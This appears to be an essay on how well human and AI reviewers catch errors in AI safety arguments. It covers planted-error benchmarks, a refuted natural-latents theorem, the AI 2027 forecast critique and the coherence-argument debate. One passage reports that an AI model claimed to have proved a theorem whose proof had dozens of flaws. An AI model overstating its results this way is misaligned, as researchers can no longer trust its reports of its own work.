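| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 11 | 58 | 45 | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 9 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
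| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |

The figures for single error types have wide margins of error, often more than ten percentage points either way, but the large differences are informative. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone told that an AI reviewed an argument therefore needs to know which AI before drawing any conclusion.

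Instructions made a large difference to the weaker reviewers. Gemini's detection rate for mathematical errors rose from 2% to 45% when the instructions told it what to check. In an earlier test, other researchers planted one error in each of 13 papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models in that test did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked specifically to find errors. Informal reviewers of safety arguments are usually asked for a general review. These tests involved only AI systems, so they don't show whether human experts would also find more errors if authors asked them to look for errors.

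Tools helped with the errors they suited. Claude Code, a coding agent running the same Claude model, found 91% of the wrong numbers because it could run programs to redo the calculations. Skepthical's advantage was largest for citations, since it was the only system that had to open the cited papers. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature. Skepthical found 53% of the misrepresented citations there, while three of the other systems found 58% to 60%. Opening the sources should also help when reviewing a safety argument that relies on other people's results, since otherwise a reviewer can only judge whether the citations sound right.

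GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best overall on the machine-learning papers, finding 81% of the errors, and it found 91% of the mathematical errors. In both fields, nearly every system found blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers, one of them on about 79,000 human reviews from machine-learning conferences, did much worse. Neither found more than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning. Their size may be part of the reason, but learning to write like a conference referee does not by itself teach a model to check a paper.

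*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) also shows that reviews people prefer can miss most logical errors, the ones that matter most in an argument. Fang and colleagues trained a small model to keep a log of a paper's claims and the evidence for them as it reads. Human judges preferred its reviews to those of every rival system on three of four measures of quality, but it found only 27% of planted logical errors. The strongest rival found 21%.

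### Errors that overturn a claim

Many planted errors would not change a paper's conclusion, but Xi and colleagues planted only errors that invalidate one of its central claims. They took papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and had two AI models rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. After they discarded trivial edits, 713 papers remained, each with one planted error. The models being tested had to list the passages most likely to contain an error, most suspicious first.

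GPT-5 did best, but the planted error was among its top three passages only 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. For the other four models, the top-ten figure ranged from 19.8% to 35.2%. Even with GPT-5, a person would have had to assess ten passages per paper to find the fatal error in about two papers out of five.

These rates are much lower than those of Litvak and of Zubeldia and colleagues, but the models were older and had to give the exact location of the error. The three sets of results don't show how much of the difference is due to better models and how much to easier errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* sensibly notes that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. GPT-5's 39% should therefore not be used as the estimate for a system that a reviewer would use in late 2026, but it is a reason to doubt that the higher rates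 apply to fatal errors.

There is less evidence on how well reviewers catch errors in proofs. Planted mathematical errors tend to be local changes to an equation, such as a wrong sign, a swapped operator or a missing factor, but a false proof can consist of correct equations with one unjustified inference between them. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing proofs in *To Err Is Human*, because some of their errors required advanced knowledge, such as the correct definition of a concept from probability theory. They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own published papers, and a checker based on GPT-5 found 60.0% of the errors overall and 66.7% of those in mathematics and formulas. The checker also identified some flawed proofs when searching published papers, including one that relied on too strong an inference from two graphs having the same summary.

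A checker that catches two-thirds of the errors in formulas is useful for finding mistakes, but it is a poor basis for certifying a proof. If a proof had three such errors and the checker caught each one independently, it would find all three only 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, an author who corrected only the reported errors would publish a proof that still had at least one.

### The cost of false alarms

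Bianchi and colleagues also measured how often their checker's objections were correct. They sampled 60 published papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, checked all 316 of its reports on those papers by hand, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Many of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The checker classed 76 of them as potentially serious and the human readers classed 86, but only 62 were classed that way by both, so experts may not agree with an AI reviewer about which of its correct objections matter.

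Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review copies of the papers without the planted errors. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and most of the false alarms were about mathematics. This is unfortunate for theoretical safety arguments, where it takes an expert to decide whether an objection to a derivation is right.

Checking an AI system's output takes time even when the system is usually right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of the scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A human referee who sends four objections has usually decided that they are worth the author's time, while an AI reviewer that sends 50 leaves most of this work to the author.

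The experimenters' own checking has limits too. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three AI models to decide which errors the reviewers had found, and compared this process with a human's judgement on only one paper. The panel was unanimous in 93.5% of its decisions, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Kohli found that AI judges are often wrong together. Litvak spot-checked his planted errors and his AI judge's decisions, but says he did not verify all of them.

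### How planted errors differ from an author's own

The best AI systems' 71% detection rate and the BMJ reviewers' 30% don't show that AI systems are better than people, because the papers, the errors and the rules for counting were all different. The BMJ reviewers were unpaid doctors and researchers who had two hours for the task and could stop once they had found enough to reject the paper. AI systems write dozens of comments and don't get bored. A fair comparison would give both the same papers with planted errors and count the false alarms of both.

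A planted error is also easier to find than a real one in that it often contradicts something elsewhere in the paper, which the experimenter left unchanged. In the example of the firm with two message filters, each of which misses one message in 100, an experimenter might change that figure to one in 1,000 in a single sentence. An attentive reader could then notice that the later calculation still used one in 100. The firm's real mistake was to believe that the filters err independently. Nothing in the text contradicts that belief, because the writers held it throughout.

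AI systems also planted many of the errors. In the FLAWS test, GPT-5 created 265 of the papers with planted errors and then ranked first at finding the errors. A model can only plant errors it can think of, and a related model can probably think of them too. Such tests therefore leave out errors that no current model would think of, which are the ones an AI reviewer would be least likely to catch.

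Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, and a reviewer's overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix. In the astrophysics test, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 18% of the misrepresented citations and 80% of the wrong numbers. If 90% of a field's errors were misrepresented citations and 10% were wrong numbers, the same reviewer would find 24% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would find 73%. Litvak considered correcting for this by assuming that error types reviewers seldom catch are more common than they appear. He admits that the correction fails for types that no system catches, such as his seven omissions.

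Omissions are the largest worry for safety arguments. The BMJ's reviewers were weak on the context of a study and Litvak's systems were weak on missing information, so people and machines both seem better at judging what is on the page than at noticing what is missing. Yet the omissions in these experiments were relatively easy to catch. Psychologists know that a paper should disclose all its measures, and a checklist can remind reviewers to look for them. The designers of the Castle Bravo test left out a reaction that they did not know was important, and no checklist of the time would have mentioned it. An argument about future AI systems is more likely to fail in this second way, because the field has little experience to base a checklist on.

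None of these experiments was designed to test AI safety arguments. Most used empirical papers from fields with settled methods, where reviewers broadly agree on what counts as an error. The design would transfer to safety arguments without much difficulty. Researchers could collect arguments that have already survived close scrutiny and plant one flaw in each. They could alter the wording of the claim, an assumption, an inference or the link to real systems, or remove a consideration that the author had dealt with. They would need to carry each change through the whole text, so that no contradiction gave it away, and to mix in unaltered arguments. Reviewers' verdicts on the altered and unaltered arguments would give the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. No trial at a medical journal has supplied this ratio, because the reviewers saw only flawed papers.

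## A false theorem in alignment theory: how it passed and how it was caught

Experimenters who plant errors know in advance what a reviewer should find, but authors don't know this about their own mistakes, and usually nobody records who read the work and what they thought of it. One exception is a false theorem that the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum. The comments there show how readers received it and how two of them refuted it.

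### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe, such as the bias of a die that someone rolls many times without knowing whether it is fair. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that X₁ give no further information about X₂ to anyone who knows the latent variable. Redundancy requires that either observation alone be enough to work out the latent variable. The temperature of a gas in a closed container meets both conditions. Measuring one small region reveals the temperature of all the gas, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by studying the molecules in a distant one.

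Alignment researchers want such variables because two minds can make identical predictions about the world and still use different concepts inside. A person instructing an AI system therefore can't assume that it has anything corresponding to the concepts in the instruction. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that fully explains how the two observations are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is natural. One direction of the proof is short. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition. If a human concept is natural, an AI system that makes the same predictions and has a variable explaining them must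 contain enough information to reconstruct the concept.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory assigns each condition an error, which is zero when the condition holds exactly. The theory also has two versions of redundancy. In the deterministic version, which the paper uses, each observation leaves almost no uncertainty about the latent variable. The stochastic version requires only that, given one observation, the other adds almost no information about the latent variable.

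A reader on the forum illustrated the difference with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature of a room. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic one would be a cruder variable, such as whether the room is in the range where mirrors fog. (As another reader pointed out, this works only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature.)

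Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data, but deterministic latents have better properties. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* includes a proof that deterministic latents are approximately unique. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable error. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They worked on the problem for most of the next four months, and on 22 August they closed the bounty by publishing their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They expected almost all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

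### The theorem and its proof

The August proof depended on a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell had posted shortly before, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose a latent variable Λ meets both stochastic redundancy conditions with an error of at most ε. Resampling replaces Λ with a new variable, Λ′, drawn at random using only X₂. If the temperature is 20 degrees in 70% of the cases where the skin looks a certain way, then Λ′ is 20 degrees in 70% of those cases. One of the redundancy errors of Λ′ is exactly zero, because X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. According to the theorem, the other error is at most 9ε.

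Both errors are KL divergences. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Here P is the actual distribution of the variables, and Q is the distribution they would have if the redundancy condition held exactly. The proof had three steps.

1. Shrink the errors. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and is otherwise a fixed blank symbol. This multiplies every error in the theorem by z. If the bound holds whenever the errors are tiny, it therefore holds for errors of any size.
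2. Swap the measure. KL divergence doesn't behave like a distance, since the divergence between A and C can be far more than the divergences from A to B and from B to C combined. But when two distributions are very close, it is almost equal to twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)². This is ordinary straight-line distance between two points, with the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates.
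3. Add up the distances. Three short moves lead from the distribution of Λ′ to the one it would have if its remaining redundancy condition held exactly. In suitable units, each move is at most √ε long. The whole path is therefore at most 3√ε, and the square of that is 9ε.

### The step that fails

The swap in the middle step is accurate only if P/Q is close to 1. Shrinking the errors makes the difference between P and Q small, but it doesn't change their ratio. Similarly, in a scale model, towers of 100 and 400 metres become 1 and 4 centimetres tall. The difference is now tiny, but one is still four times as tall as the other.

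Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who found the flaw, explained it with two distributions over two outcomes. The first outcome has probability zp under P and zq under Q, and the second outcome takes up the rest. When z is small, the two measures are approximately:

KL divergence = z(p ln(p/q) − p + q)

twice the squared Hellinger distance = 2z(√p − √q)²

The term −p + q comes from the second outcome. Both measures are proportional to z, so z cancels in their ratio, and shrinking z does not improve the approximation.

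| p | q | KL divergence | Twice the squared Hellinger distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.00484z | 0.00476z | 1.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.61z | 2z | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 362z | 162z | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 82,104z | 19,602z | 4.2 |

Replacing the KL divergence with the Hellinger-based approximation introduces an error of about 2% when p and q differ by a tenth. When p is 100 times q, the KL divergence is more than double the approximation, and the ratio between them grows without limit as p/q increases. A correct bound on the Hellinger distance therefore does not bound the KL divergence.

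The error is easy to miss even after someone has pointed to the right line. Gillen and Harwood's comment identified a term in the approximation that should have vanished as the errors shrank but didn't. One of the two authors replied that the whole expression is multiplied by P, so the term does go to zero, and that the problem was "not obviously a fatal flaw". With that factor the term does go to zero, but the rest of the expression goes to zero at the same rate. After rechecking the code and mathematics, the authors agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 and that their construction did not ensure this.

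### Two months of readers

A counterexample proved the theorem false, which the invalid step alone had not done. Both the authors and the critics had at first mistaken such counterexamples for computer errors.

The first readers mostly offered congratulations. One, who wrote a helpful summary of the August result, mentioned having read only its recap of the problem. Another studied the second half of the August proof closely enough to try, unsuccessfully, to shorten it. That half relied on the resampling theorem, which contained the flaw. In a comment on the resampling theorem, a reader wrote that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that they were "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense. The suspicion was justified, because the error came from combining the shrinking step with the swap that followed it. But the reader only asked how the authors had thought of the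 technique.

Gillen and Harwood worked through the published proof closely because they wanted to improve its bound. They had originally planned to try for the bounty to get experience with natural latents, but the authors closed it just before they started. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) write that they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days understanding and verifying it.

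They found the flaw with a computer search. One of the two recalled in the comments that they had already gone through the proof carefully and "felt confident of every step". They wanted evidence that a constant smaller than 9 was possible, so they wrote a program to search for the distributions with the largest error. It returned one whose error was more than ten times ε. The same researcher was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for a bug in the code.

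It was reasonable to suspect that rounding had produced the apparent violation. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and the counterexamples involved extremely small probabilities, in one later case 10⁻⁹¹. Subtracting that from 1 in ordinary arithmetic gives exactly 1. Gillen and Harwood therefore recalculated with sympy, a program that can keep as many digits as the user asks for, and the violation remained. Sympy also turned out to have a bug that occasionally dropped precision without warning, and they later switched to Mathematica. In October 2025 they posted the counterexample. With Lorell's help they found stronger counterexamples, in which the error can be an arbitrarily large multiple of ε, so no constant could make the theorem true.

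The authors had run their own search before publishing. They included a plot of the results, which suggested that the true constant was about 8, and attributed some irregularities to failures of the search program. When they saw the counterexample, one of them admitted that they had also found similar cases and "thought it was just numerical error", and congratulated the critics on using exact arithmetic.

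So two teams saw evidence against the theorem, and both explained it away because they had read the proof and believed it. Their mistakes were correlated in the sense of the earlier calculations, and the shared cause was the text under review. In adversarial checking generally, a search program produces candidate counterexamples, but a person has to decide which ones are false alarms, and someone who has already accepted the argument will tend to dismiss real ones too. Harwood and Gillen avoided this mistake because they needed to know why the numbers were wrong before they could continue their own project.

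### How much one case can prove

Cases like this become known only when somebody finds the error, so we can't use this one to estimate how often errors are caught or how many other theorems in alignment theory are false. Most of those theorems have probably never had two readers spend 20 hours on them, let alone write a search program.

The theorem was also unusually easy to refute. It made a claim about every distribution of three variables, so a computer could test many of them, and one counterexample was enough to disprove it. No program can search for counterexamples to a prose argument that future AI systems will want to deceive people. If careful readers can approve an invalid step in a proof this short and explicit, they are unlikely to catch errors more reliably in prose arguments, but this case doesn't show how much less reliable they are.

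This single case is enough to disprove the belief that an argument must be sound if competent, motivated people have checked it line by line and found nothing wrong. Gillen and Harwood were ideal reviewers by the usual standards. They knew the subject, had plenty of time and meant to build on the result. If asked the day before they ran their search, they would have endorsed the proof.

An open comment thread combined with a numerical search caught the error, after reading alone had failed several times. The critics published their objection and code publicly. The authors posted updates as they checked the objection, and soon put the chance of a fundamental flaw in a large part of their theory above 80%. They later added a correction to the top of the August post. A defender of informal review could fairly count this as a success, since the theorem stood for about two months and few academic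 journals correct an error as quickly.

The damage was also limited. Wentworth and Lorell explain in the forum post of *Natural Latents* that they had rewritten an earlier paper around deterministic latents after "proving" that these exist whenever stochastic ones do. The theorems in the new paper don't use the resampling result, so the error doesn't affect them. But the authors can no longer be sure that a stochastic latent found in real data always has a deterministic counterpart to which those theorems apply.

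### Repairing the theorem

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the counterexample, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that replaces KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares each of two distributions with their average, then averages the two results. Since the average always contains half of P, the ratio of P to the average can never exceed 2, which rules out the huge ratios that broke the original proof. The square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so the proof can add up short moves directly, without shrinking or swapping.

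If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the resampled variable has one error of zero and another of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both original errors equal ε, this bound is 9ε, which has the same constant as the false theorem. Lorell also proved a matching bound for mediation. But a bound on one measure doesn't give the same bound on another, and he wasn't sure whether to rebuild the rest of the theory on the new measure.

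The August theorem, about deterministic latents, therefore had no proof in terms of KL divergence. Harwood and Gillen spent part of the following months looking for a proof or a counterexample, and reported in January 2026 that they had found neither. They were fairly confident the theorem was true. In the worst case their searches found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They suggested an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

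It took seven months to find a valid proof. On 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models, Lorell announced one, written in the proof assistant Lean. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The conclusion of the 2025 argument was therefore true, although the argument was unsound and the resampling theorem it relied on is false.

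Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose and told a reader that he had not gone over its internals very carefully. In 2025 that would have been a reason to ignore the proof. Working without a formal check, another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Fable, an Anthropic model, to prove the same theorem, and it claimed to have succeeded. When he asked it to formalise the proof, it found and fixed dozens of flaws over the next week. He gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the result was real.

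A reader worried that the formal statement might not be the one people meant. The best answer came from someone who had written his own Lean version of the conjecture before Lorell's announcement, without AI help. He connected Lorell's proof to his own statement with a little extra code, and Lean accepted it. This check could mislead only if both people had misstated the theorem in compatible ways. Another reader asked a team of AI models to look for discrepancies, and they found none. This is weaker evidence because AI models' errors tend to be correlated.

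Contributors then reduced the constant, first to 698 and later to 96. One reader had an AI model check the 698 version. The check found that the proof was valid, but that the improvement applied to an intermediate result and the main theorem in the file still had 1,771. Another contributor reported that the constant can't be below 1.948. Lorell's experiments had suggested a value of about 1.84, so numerical searches had again missed the worst cases.

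A reader proposed a neater version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent must have a mediation error no larger than the stochastic one's. Another reader's AI model refuted it with a simple family of cases. In each case, X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with a small probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing. Its redundancy error is proportional to λ, but any deterministic latent that meets the new requirement has a redundancy error at least 1/λ times as large, and this factor grows without limit as λ shrinks. The first reader agreed that the neater version was false.

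One contributor extended the theorem from two observations to any number, mostly with the help of an OpenAI model. He had read and approved the formal statements and definitions, but later noticed that he had proved a bound for a weaker condition than he intended. He had meant to cover latent variables that an observer can recover from any single observation, like the temperature of a gas. His theorem instead covered those that an observer can recover from all the observations but one, like the bias of a die, since any 999 of 1,000 rolls reveal it fairly well but one roll reveals hardly anything. With two observations the conditions are the same, because leaving one out leaves exactly one, so comparing his statement with Lorell's theorem in the original case could not have revealed the mistake. Lean had accepted the proof because it was valid for the theorem as written. He later added proofs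 for the condition he had intended and for every case in between.

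## Well-known AI safety arguments that critics later faulted

The resampling theorem had a small audience, and everyone agreed it was false once critics produced a counterexample. Critics of better-known arguments can rarely offer anything so decisive, and the authors often deny that there is a fault. The four cases here are a forecast, a philosophical argument that appeals to theorems, and two papers whose proofs are less controversial than the conclusions people drew from them.

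### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. One of its research supplements forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

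Hundreds of people reviewed the text before publication, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, which thanks 79 of them by name, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Few safety arguments have had so many readers before publication. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error.

The list of people thanked for reviewing AI 2027 is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the project did not claim that they agreed with the text. It includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that each passage was less likely and less plausible than the one before. Some reviewers saw only parts of the text, and the list also includes Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast.

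The forecast relied on time horizons, a measure developed by METR. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR had found that horizons were growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The forecast's simpler method started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and calculated when the horizon would reach the level of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set that level at a month and a half of work, and his co-author Eli Lifland set it at ten years. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

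If the first doubling takes a time T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the first n doublings take:

time = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

The forecast's central values were T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, so n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer but takes only about eight more months to reach.

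The AI 2027 timelines forecast described its curve in words but gave no equation. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out the equation from the code and published it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on 19 June 2025. A Reddit user had changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. A forecast that hardly depends on how capable AI is today is not really an extrapolation from data about AI. The forecast also fixed α, the fraction by which each doubling of the time horizon is faster than the last, at exactly 10% in every simulation, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

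The "exponential" option wasn't exponential either, because the model assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied this to every curve. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

The authors preferred a second, more complicated method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up presented a curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but the program never used that curve. It used each forecaster's own dates, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up listed these dates in a table but still gave the impression that the program used the fitted curve.

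The team had also widely shared a graph whose caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15% instead of 10%, and whose curve did not come from any run of the model. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

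Together, these faults affect most layers of the argument. The graph and the word "exponential" misstated what the model did. The fixed 10% was an unsupported assumption, and the argument skipped a step by not using the RE-Bench curve. A commenter on the critique questioned the argument's link to the real world, pointing out that METR's tasks are well specified and come with tests, unlike much AI research.

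Peter Johnson had already pointed Lifland to some problems, but he didn't write a long post about them. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had worked with the simulation code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it "seemed pretty sus". That reader still missed the full extent of the problem and many of the other faults. Similarly, a reader of the resampling proof distrusted its shrinking step but went no further.

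An early version of titotal's critique also made a mistake, saying that the write-up left out the forecasters' own RE-Bench dates, which were in the table. After learning of this, titotal corrected the post and apologised, but maintained that the write-up was misleading.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, replied in the comments and paid titotal $500. They agreed that the shared graph did not represent the model. They also dropped their argument that growth was superexponential because companies now release models sooner after training them. The shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against superexponential growth. They accepted that the write-up should have explained the adjusted RE-Bench dates and that the exponential option sped up. At first they wrote that the critique would not significantly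 change their median forecast, but later edited this to say it plausibly would.

They defended the rest, including modelling things for which no data existed and adjusting results by judgement, and called the model the "least bad" one available. One reader replied that a forecast's rigour isn't judged relative to other forecasts, and that intuitions from people with good track records are a different kind of evidence from an extrapolation of existing trends. Another thought the calculations had only ever served to check that the authors' worldview was not obviously unreasonable. If so, even a perfect review of the model would have left the main reasons for the forecast unexamined.

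The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the 79 named reviewers, defended the curve in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. He agreed the nanosecond experiment showed that something was wrong, but thought the model was only meant to run forward from the present. He also thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, where much better models are possible.

Lifland explained his reasons for the curve in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), recorded some months before its release in August 2026. He expects AI systems eventually to outperform the best people on tasks of any length. Their time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument about what will eventually happen, but it doesn't give a date. The interviewer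 asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 and not, say, 2053. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations, and said he had relied mainly on his intuitions about how much harder longer tasks are.

In his newer model he gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, with a wide range of possible shapes. He has dropped the fixed 10% but become more confident in the assumption that titotal attacked most. His median date for a superhuman coder was originally 2030. In the interview he gave 2032 for a slightly easier milestone, though he thought he might soon move it earlier. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to 2030. New evidence about AI progress also influenced these changes, so they don't show how much effect the critique had. If a superhuman coder did arrive in 2027, that wouldn't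 show that the original model was sound either.

### Would a journal have caught the errors?

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the critique in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He had argued for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he saw this episode as vindication. Mowshowitz called that absurd, since a qualified stranger had read the work closely, the authors had replied within days and paid him, and the model was improving. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote, and he called traditional peer review completely broken.

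A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post made a better case for journals than Cowen had. The reader argued that an independent editor would have asked for this kind of review before publication, and the authors would have had to satisfy the referees. Most people who read the original story will never see the critique, and they lack the time and expertise to check the methods, so they see pages of supplements and assume that the authors know what they are doing. Another commenter, replying to similar criticism, said that the draft had circulated very widely before publication, with a lot of discussion of technical disagreements.

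The evidence on referees does not support Cowen's view. The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper and missed about 70% of its major errors. A referee with two hours for AI 2027's supplements would probably have asked why the curve had that shape. A careful one might also have noticed that the forecasters' RE-Bench dates didn't match the fitted curve. To confirm that the program didn't use the fitted curve, a referee would have had to read the code, which few do.

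But Mowshowitz's system has a serious gap. The critique exists because the story became famous. By titotal's own account, they had been happy to dismiss AI 2027 until it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. An argument with 500 readers would probably never get such a review, and a famous one gets it only after most of its audience has formed an opinion. (The team had reported almost a million visitors within weeks of publication.)

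The audience also based its opinion very little on its own examination of the model. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight recalls that everyone cheered when the story came out and booed when the critique did. dynomight declined to judge the technical questions, saying that an opinion worth caring about would take at least a couple of weeks to form. Most of the people who cheered or booed can't have spent that long, so their reactions were worth little.

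Hundreds of people read the text, but the most useful change would probably have been to pay one outsider to run the program for a week with unusual inputs. That person could have found most of what titotal found. This would have been a smaller step than sending the work to a journal, since it requires no editor or anonymous referees, but the authors would have had to hire someone who might embarrass them.

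### The coherence argument

An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. According to a well-known argument, agents who do anything else can be exploited. For example, someone might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. A trader could sell them three swaps that end with the original fruit, leaving them three pennies poorer.

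AI safety researchers argued that if every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks losing out, capable AI systems will presumably come to behave like maximisers, and a powerful maximiser with the wrong utilities would be dangerous. No referee approved this argument as a whole. It spread through papers and posts, many of which referred to "coherence theorems" without giving details.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked for the theorems that are said to state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones worse than some other available strategy) unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The AI safety community had discussed the subject for about fifteen years, but he concluded that no such theorems exist and that writers who had tried to be precise would have noticed. He considered coherence arguments a moderately important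 part of the basic case for existential risk from AI.

The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. The theorem doesn't cover dominated strategies, so a separate argument has to show that violating any of the conditions leads to a dominated strategy. This is easiest to show for circular preferences like those in the fruit example, and much harder for completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

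Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Norway. If it were indifferent, adding a free dinner in Rome would make it prefer Rome. If it still has no preference with the dinner included, its preferences are incomplete. It can then swap Rome with the dinner for Norway, and Norway for Rome without the dinner. Each swap is acceptable to it, but it ends up with something worse than it had at the start.

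The agent could have avoided this apparent exploitation by refusing the second swap. It could follow a rule of never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already given up. It would then keep the trip to Norway, and no sequence of offers could leave it with less than it had, although its preferences would still be incomplete. A defender of the argument can answer that, after accepting the Norway trip, such an agent behaves as if it preferred Norway to a plain trip to Rome. Perhaps enough choices of this kind would make it look like an ordinary maximiser. Whether this is enough to support the conclusion depends on how closely the agent's behaviour must resemble a maximiser's before the worry about AI applies.

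Many of the replies to Thornley concerned his title. One commenter, who had skimmed the post, asked how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could fail to be a coherence theorem, and Thornley answered that the post's second sentence defined the term. Another objected that the definition was uncharitable because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's most prominent advocate, had used the term more loosely, for results showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Coherence theorems do exist under the looser definition, but each one supports a weaker conclusion.

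In an early exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader praised *There are no coherence theorems* for showing that Yudkowsky could write with such confidence and be wrong, "if this post is right". A reply said that the post did seem wrong and that the central issue was whether completeness can be defended. The commenter was too busy to write up the details but said that someone presumably would. The praise was conditional and the objection gave little detail, so neither tells a reader much about the argument.

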